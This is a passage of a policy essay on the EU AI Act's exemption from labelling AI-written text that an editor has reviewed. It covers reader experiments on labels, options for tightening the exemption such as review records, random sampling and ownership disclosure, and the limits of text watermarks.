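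In interviews after the Dutch experiment, 22 of the 34 remaining participants nevertheless preferred the detailed notice, the kind that had reduced subscriptions. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, adds that 24 of the 34 wanted governments to regulate AI notices in news, and argues that they don't share the AI Act's assumption that human oversight makes a notice unnecessary. Several suggested a short notice with a button for more detail. Others wanted one statement covering the whole outlet, or a mark for articles made without AI. The sample is small and mostly aged 25 to 34, so it can't establish what the public wants, but it does show that people can want detailed notices and still subscribe less when they see them.

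### When the absence of a label looks like a guarantee

If some AI content carries a label, people may take the rest for human work. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

Suppose AI wrote 400 of every 1,000 articles about an election. If nobody uses labels, a reader who knows this should give any article a 40% chance of being AI-written. If publishers label 300 of the 400, AI wrote only 100 of the 700 unlabeled articles, so the chance for an unlabeled article falls to about 14%. The reader is right to be less suspicious of unlabeled articles on average, but the publishers of those 100 articles benefit from other publishers' honesty.

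The editorial exemption makes it less reliable to infer that an unlabelled article was written by a person, because many unlabelled articles will be AI texts that somebody has reviewed. Few readers are likely to know that the law allows this.

The evidence for the effect is mixed. Wittenberg and colleagues, who didn't test it themselves, note that it fits earlier findings on warning labels but cite the study of AI-labelled headlines as a reason for doubt.

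Even if the effect is real, it may have little influence on political views. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the message moved people about one point more when they thought a human expert had written it than when they thought an AI had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reader who mistakes an AI article for human work is therefore unlikely to be much more persuaded by it. Implied authenticity is a bigger worry for pictures, because people often treat them as evidence.

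### What the experiments haven't tested

None of these experiments put a label on articles at a real news site and followed its readers for months. Most participants saw a label once or for a few minutes. People might stop noticing a label they see every day, or they might gradually come to distrust a site that has one on every page. Experiments this short can't show which is more likely.

Participants also had to read the message. In real life, a label could put people off reading it at all, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design can't capture this. This is probably the most important gap, since a label that halved an article's readership would prevent more persuasion than one that made each reader slightly more sceptical.

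Most participants were Americans or Britons from paid online panels, who may know more about AI than the average newspaper reader. Some of the research is also old for this field. In the 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues, participants read messages from GPT-4o in July 2024, and the experiments on pictures date from late 2023. Public attitudes to AI may have changed since then. The British experiment of July 2026 used a much newer model and still found no effect from the label, but it tested a chatbot rather than an article.

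The effect of a label may also depend on the style of the message. The messages in the American experiment relied on evidence, which can persuade no matter who presents it. A moving personal story might lose much more of its persuasive power if readers learned that a machine had invented the person telling it. A fact-checker should catch an invented person before a reviewed article is published, but an unreviewed site has no one to check.

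### Other reasons to label

A label can be useful without changing anyone's opinion. People may simply want to know how something was made, and participants in the experiments on pictures found AI labels better than fact-checking labels at explaining this. A label may also prompt some readers to check, as the requests for sources in the Dutch experiment suggest, although most of those readers said they were mainly curious about the subject.

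Labels could also help researchers measure how much of the news AI writes. But the editorial exemption covers reviewed articles, so a count of labels would miss the most careful users of AI. Watermarks could help researchers identify some of these articles.

A labelling duty helps regulators because nobody needs to prove an article false or harmful. The exemption removes much of this advantage.

The most promising use of disclosure may be to help platforms limit how many people see AI-written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. A platform could read the machine-readable marks in AI-written articles and recommend those articles less often, which would limit a campaign's audience even if a visible label would not have changed anyone's mind. The editorial exemption doesn't affect these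 marks. But the mark is the same whether or not an editor has checked the article, so a platform that relied on it alone would also recommend carefully edited newspaper articles less often.

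## How could the exemptions be narrowed without harming the press?

On 9 July 2026, in the Lexbase case, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out the conditions a publisher must meet to qualify for the GDPR's journalism exemption. On 20 July the European Commission approved its conditions for publishing AI-written text without a label. Both sets of conditions depend on how a publisher works and require somebody to check the facts, and neither requires a press card.

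| | Journalism under the GDPR | Reviewed text under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Regular or professional editing, or selection under an editorial policy | Review of the substance, or an editor who can approve, change or reject it |
| Fact-checking | Required | Required |
| Professional ethics | Required | Optional evidence |
| Responsible person | Not mentioned | Required, with published contact details |
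| What the test covers | The publisher's activity, including unpublished material | Each published text |
| Legal force | Binding | Guidance |

The Commission is stricter about editing than the Court. Under the Court's test, a publisher can reproduce a document unchanged if an editorial policy guided the choice and someone verified the facts. Under the Commission's test, simply having a policy is not enough. This difference makes sense because a chatbot's article may contain errors that nobody has seen, whereas a court judgment already has an author who answers for it.

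The Court is stricter about ethics, so an obvious way to tighten the AI rule would be to borrow its ethics condition.

### Who would the ethics condition exclude?

As in data protection law, the condition could be following a journalists' code or answering to a body that enforces one. Requiring only a code would exclude hardly anyone, because the owner of a content farm can easily copy one onto a website. Requiring oversight by such a body would give readers somewhere to complain, but it would also exclude many people who check their work carefully.

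A blogger may find that the local press council admits only publishing companies. Article 85 of the GDPR covers researchers separately, so the Court's condition for journalism does not affect them under that article. The AI Act has only one exemption for reviewed text, and a research centre would have to adopt journalists' ethics to keep it. Campaigners would be most at risk if judges also required independence. Lindahl's *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application* (2026), a Swedish law firm's commentary, lists editorial independence among the standards publishers should check, although the Court's list does not include it.

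I would not make press council membership a condition of the exemption. People who are not members would have to label work they had checked, and although a label is a small burden, readers tend to trust labelled work less. The condition would do little harm to a company that can afford the fees.

TASZ's *Third Party Intervention* argues that the purpose of the data processing should decide who gets the journalism exemption. This test protects campaigners well in data protection law, but it can't work for AI-written text. The labelling duty covers only text published to inform the public, so everyone with the duty would qualify for the exemption.

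Data protection law shouldn't adopt the Commission's demand for a published contact either. Under the AI Act, an anonymous blogger can add a label instead of giving a contact. Under data protection law she would have no such choice, and might have to reveal her identity to the people she was investigating.

### Records, samples and volume

The best-developed proposal is to require a record of each review. The first draft of the code of practice included this requirement, but the final code dropped it after journalists' unions objected. A narrower version could meet much of their objection. When an editor approves an article, the publisher's system would store the date and a hash of the text, a short string of characters that changes if the text does. An authority with a specific reason to doubt an article could ask for that one record and compare the hash with the published page.

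The authority would learn when somebody approved the text and whether it changed afterwards, but nothing about drafts, sources or the editor's reasons. The AI Act already requires authorities to protect confidential information that they obtain in this way. The technique is also familiar, because the code that Bontcheva and colleagues drafted requires AI companies to offer a signed file with a hash and a timestamp to anyone who checks a text for AI marks.

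The method has flaws. Correcting even a comma changes the hash, so the system must make a new record after every correction. A record also can't prove that the editor read anything. And a hostile authority could ask a newspaper for hundreds of records to waste its time. Media companies could therefore continue using their existing procedures, as the final code allows, while energy companies and political parties kept the records.

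Random sampling would make such records more useful. Suppose an authority picks five articles at random from the company with 40 websites, whose single editor can properly check 48 of its 500 daily articles. The chance that the editor properly checked all five is less than one in 100,000. If a publisher skips review for one article in ten, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one unreviewed article. A careful newspaper that misses one in a hundred would still have an 18% chance of a lapse appearing in a sample that size, so an authority should penalise patterns rather than single lapses.

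The final code contains no sampling scheme. The nearest proposal is in WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice*, which asked AI companies to give their compliance documents, except trade secrets, to anyone who requested them, without requiring a reason. If newspapers had to do the same, people could easily use requests to harass them. Sampling by officials is less open to abuse, but only if the selection is random. A regulator that dislikes a newspaper could deliberately choose its corruption stories and claim the selection was random, so a press council or an outside auditor should draw the sample for media companies.

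A third possibility is for the authority to presume inadequate review when a publisher puts out more than, say, 50 public-interest texts a day per reviewer. The publisher would then have to show that it had reviewed them properly. This would restrict free expression very little, because officials would count articles without judging their content. Signatories to the code outside the media must describe the staff they assign to reviews, which would give the authority half the data it needs.

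The code currently makes duties on review policies proportionate to a publisher's size and resources, so a company with one editor and 500 articles a day can argue for light duties because it is small. Volume would be a better measure than staff numbers, but a company could evade a volume rule by listing freelancers who never read anything or by dividing its sites among several companies. Some high-volume publishing is also legitimate. On election night, a newspaper might publish an AI-written report for each of 2,000 towns, using official results and a format that an editor had tested. Under the Commission's guidelines, those reports probably need a label already unless somebody checks each one.

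None of these measures would affect an organisation that hires enough editors to check 500 accurate but one-sided articles a day, because it would have the records and the staff.

### Certificates and registers

Independent certifiers could assess a publisher's procedures so that officials don't have to. In the Journalism Trust Initiative, for example, which the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders started, an outlet answers standard questions about matters such as its ownership, corrections and editorial process, and publishes the answers. It can then hire an outside auditor to check them. The auditor examines how the outlet works and doesn't judge its opinions.

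Voluntary certification would suit a mid-sized news site that isn't well known and wants to show that it is serious. The Commission already lets publishers use professional standards as evidence of review, so an authority could accept a certificate today without a change in the law. Making certificates compulsory would be dangerous, because a two-person local site may not be able to afford an audit, and exempting only certified outlets would create a licensing system run by private companies.

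A certificate is also only as reliable as the examination behind it. Lexbase got its certificate from a public authority that did not ask whether the company edited or verified anything. Even a thorough audit covers an outlet's procedures only at one moment, and the outlet could stop following them the next month.

A public register of approved media would be simpler for everyone to use but more dangerous, and I think it would do more harm than the loophole it closed. Whoever keeps the register decides who is a journalist, and a government that controls the keeper can remove its critics. The threat of removal is enough to influence coverage, because an editor who depends on annual renewal will think about it before publishing. Romania's data protection authority put pressure on reporters with only a letter about fines.

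The final code is closer to a status list than it appears, because only regulated media companies can use its lighter route. This is acceptable because others can still use the exemption if they do slightly more to show that they qualify.

A better register would list claims instead of journalists. Any publisher that relied on the exemption would say so in a fixed place on its website, in a sentence such as "We use AI to write some articles, and an editor checks each one before publication." Nobody would need to approve the sentence. Researchers could count the sites that make the claim, and a fact-checker who found an invented quotation on one of them would have a specific false statement to report. On a commercial site, a false claim might also count as misleading under EU consumer law, which would let consumer groups act. Honest newsrooms would lose a little trust, though probably less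 than if they had to label every article.

### Paid texts and hidden owners

California's legislature narrowed its anti-SLAPP law in 2003 by taking the special motion to strike away from companies defending their own sales claims. A similar change to the AI Act could remove the exemption from texts that somebody pays to have published, and from companies' reports about their own business. An energy company would then have to label its AI-written sustainability report even if its compliance department had checked it.

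The exemptions would have to depend on who pays for an article. They would still cover articles funded by subscribers, who are paying for information, but not articles that a company pays for about itself, because the company is buying influence. The change would affect newspapers only in their sponsored articles, which normally carry a notice anyway.

The Commission already has a comparable rule for deep fakes, under which content that is purely commercial and recognisable as such can't use the lighter label for art and satire. Extending that rule to text would do little harm to free expression, but it would also bring little benefit, because it wouldn't affect a donor who finances a whole outlet or a party that writes its own articles.

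Disclosing ownership would help more in those cases, because people seem to discount a message when they learn what its sender wants. Under the Commission's approach, the published contact can be a company, a person or a job title, so the company with 40 websites could list a different editorial address on each. A rule could instead require anyone who relies on the exemption to name the ultimate owner and list the other sites under the same control. The European Media Freedom Act already requires media companies to publish their owners' names, so the rule would extend this to other publishers and add the list of sites.

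The list of outlets is the more valuable half of the disclosure. A reader who sees that one company runs 40 local papers, all reporting the same kind of crime on the same day, can tell without a regulator's help that the coverage is probably coordinated.

Disclosure of donors needs more caution. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian law that made civil society groups register and describe themselves as foreign-funded if they received enough money from abroad. Governments can use such rules to stigmatise their critics. A list of owners and sister sites is much safer than a list of everyone who gave €500, although it would miss some wealthy backers who own nothing.

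### Art and satire

WITNESS also argues that the code should set a minimum standard of disclosure for creative work and treat the label as part of the work, because people repost and remix videos, and viewers may not recognise a joke in its new setting. The final code is less strict. It allows a film's notice to appear in the credits, on a ticket or on the packaging, and an online video's notice to appear beside the frame, so copies of the video don't include the notice.

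A small icon inside the frame would survive in many copies of a clip, but comedians would reasonably object that it spoils some works. A hidden mark in the file is better for satire, provided that platforms read it and show a notice when the clip appears somewhere new.

### How much can hidden marks do?

The AI company must add hidden marks whether or not an editor later reviews the text. If the marks were reliable, the exemption from visible labels would matter much less, because an authority or researcher could still find out that AI had written an article.

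Text is the hardest material to mark. A PDF or Word file can carry signed information about its origin, but that information is lost when someone copies the words into a website. Only a watermark in the words themselves can remain.

In one common kind of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves each time a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), and the software nudges the model towards one half. The model usually has several reasonable choices, so readers don't notice. A detector with the key counts how many tokens come from the favoured halves. In human writing, about 50% do by chance. Suppose the nudge raises this to 70%, and that rewriting destroys the pattern in half of the text.

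| Text | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens found | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 100 | 140 | 5.7 |
| 200 tokens, half rewritten | 100 | 120 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 tokens, half rewritten | 500 | 600 | 6.3 |

The first and third results would almost never happen by chance. But two or three in every thousand short human texts would score as high as the second, so an authority that screened thousands of articles would accuse some innocent writers. Length matters for this reason, and the code doesn't require watermarks on texts below 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which leaves out most headlines and social media posts.

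Schmitt and colleagues argue that a watermark is unlikely to survive a journalist's revisions, and they see a contradiction between the human oversight that the law encourages and the permanent marking that it requires. This is less of a problem for the editorial exemption, because an editor who rewrites half an article has probably reviewed it, so it needs no label. An article published straight from a chatbot does need a label, and it keeps its watermark. An authority that finds a strong watermark in an unlabelled article therefore has good reason to ask who reviewed it, but not proof that nobody did, since a careful editor may find nothing to change.

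Deliberate paraphrase is a more serious problem. A publisher can have a second model reword the whole article, with no human involved, and remove most of the first model's watermark. The article is still detectable if the second model adds its own watermark, but otherwise little of the watermark is left to detect.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easy to avoid watermarks. Software adds most text watermarks while the model is writing, and people who run the model themselves can switch that software off. A developer can instead try to train the model to produce watermarked text on its own, but further training by someone else may weaken the watermark.

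Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* reports that the code's first draft called for marking at the model level and that the drafters later removed this. The organisation, which brings together technology companies, media and civil society groups, acknowledges the case against such a requirement, since a model is a general-purpose component and the duty could burden small and open-source developers. But it was concerned that an idea with broad support in 2023 had disappeared during a short consultation.

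WITNESS thought the removal left a gap that no later duty could close, because private users of open-weight models don't have to mark anything. It proposed that developers build in the mark, that people who modify a model preserve it where they can, and that websites that distribute models check for it. This would cover people who use a model without modifying it, probably including many cheap content farms, but it wouldn't stop an operation like CopyCop, which already modifies its models. The final code only encourages model developers to help. For the most powerful models, the Commission says that marking may form part of the measures developers must take against systemic risks, which gives it some room to press them.

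Detection also has practical limits. Companies may restrict their detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead, so ordinary readers may have no way to check an article. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, an investigator may have to try each company's detector in turn.

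The simplest reform would require platforms to preserve the marks, which the Commission now only encourages, and it would restrict nobody's speech. Requiring platforms to show readers a label whenever they find a mark would go further, but it would also label the reviewed newspaper articles that the law exempts. Platforms could skip the label for outlets with an accepted media declaration, but then bloggers would carry it and large publishers would not. I would require platforms to preserve the marks and give researchers access to them, and leave visible labels on text to publishers.

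### The case for leaving the exemption alone

The rules have applied for only four months, and there are few if any proven cases of a publisher falsely claiming that an editor had reviewed its articles. Because content farms mostly ignore the labelling duty, tightening the exemption would mainly add work for publishers who obey the law.

Editors who fear questions about each review may also avoid AI for useful work, such as translating a story for a minority-language audience, or may label every article. Labelling every article would weaken the label for everyone, because readers couldn't use it to tell which articles somebody had checked. Partnership on AI warns that badly designed notices can lead people to ignore labels or to doubt authentic content.

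The strongest argument for leaving the exemption alone is that labels had little effect in the experiments, and even a small burden on the press is hard to justify if readers gain very little. That argument would be much weaker if labels turned out to discourage people from reading an article at all.

The lack of proven abuse is weaker evidence than it seems, because a false claim of review leaves little trace. Even the Swedish people-search sites, whose victims knew what to complain about, operated for years before the regulator acted.

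This uncertainty favours measures that would produce evidence with little burden. A public statement that a publisher relies on the exemption, a list of its sister sites and a duty on platforms to preserve marks would all show how people use the exemption without involving officials in editing. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines in the light of experience and could recommend the first two measures without new legislation, though only lawmakers could make them binding. If the evidence showed a problem, companies outside the media could then be required to keep records. Newspapers should be the last to face new duties, because readers can already identify their editors and sue their publishers.
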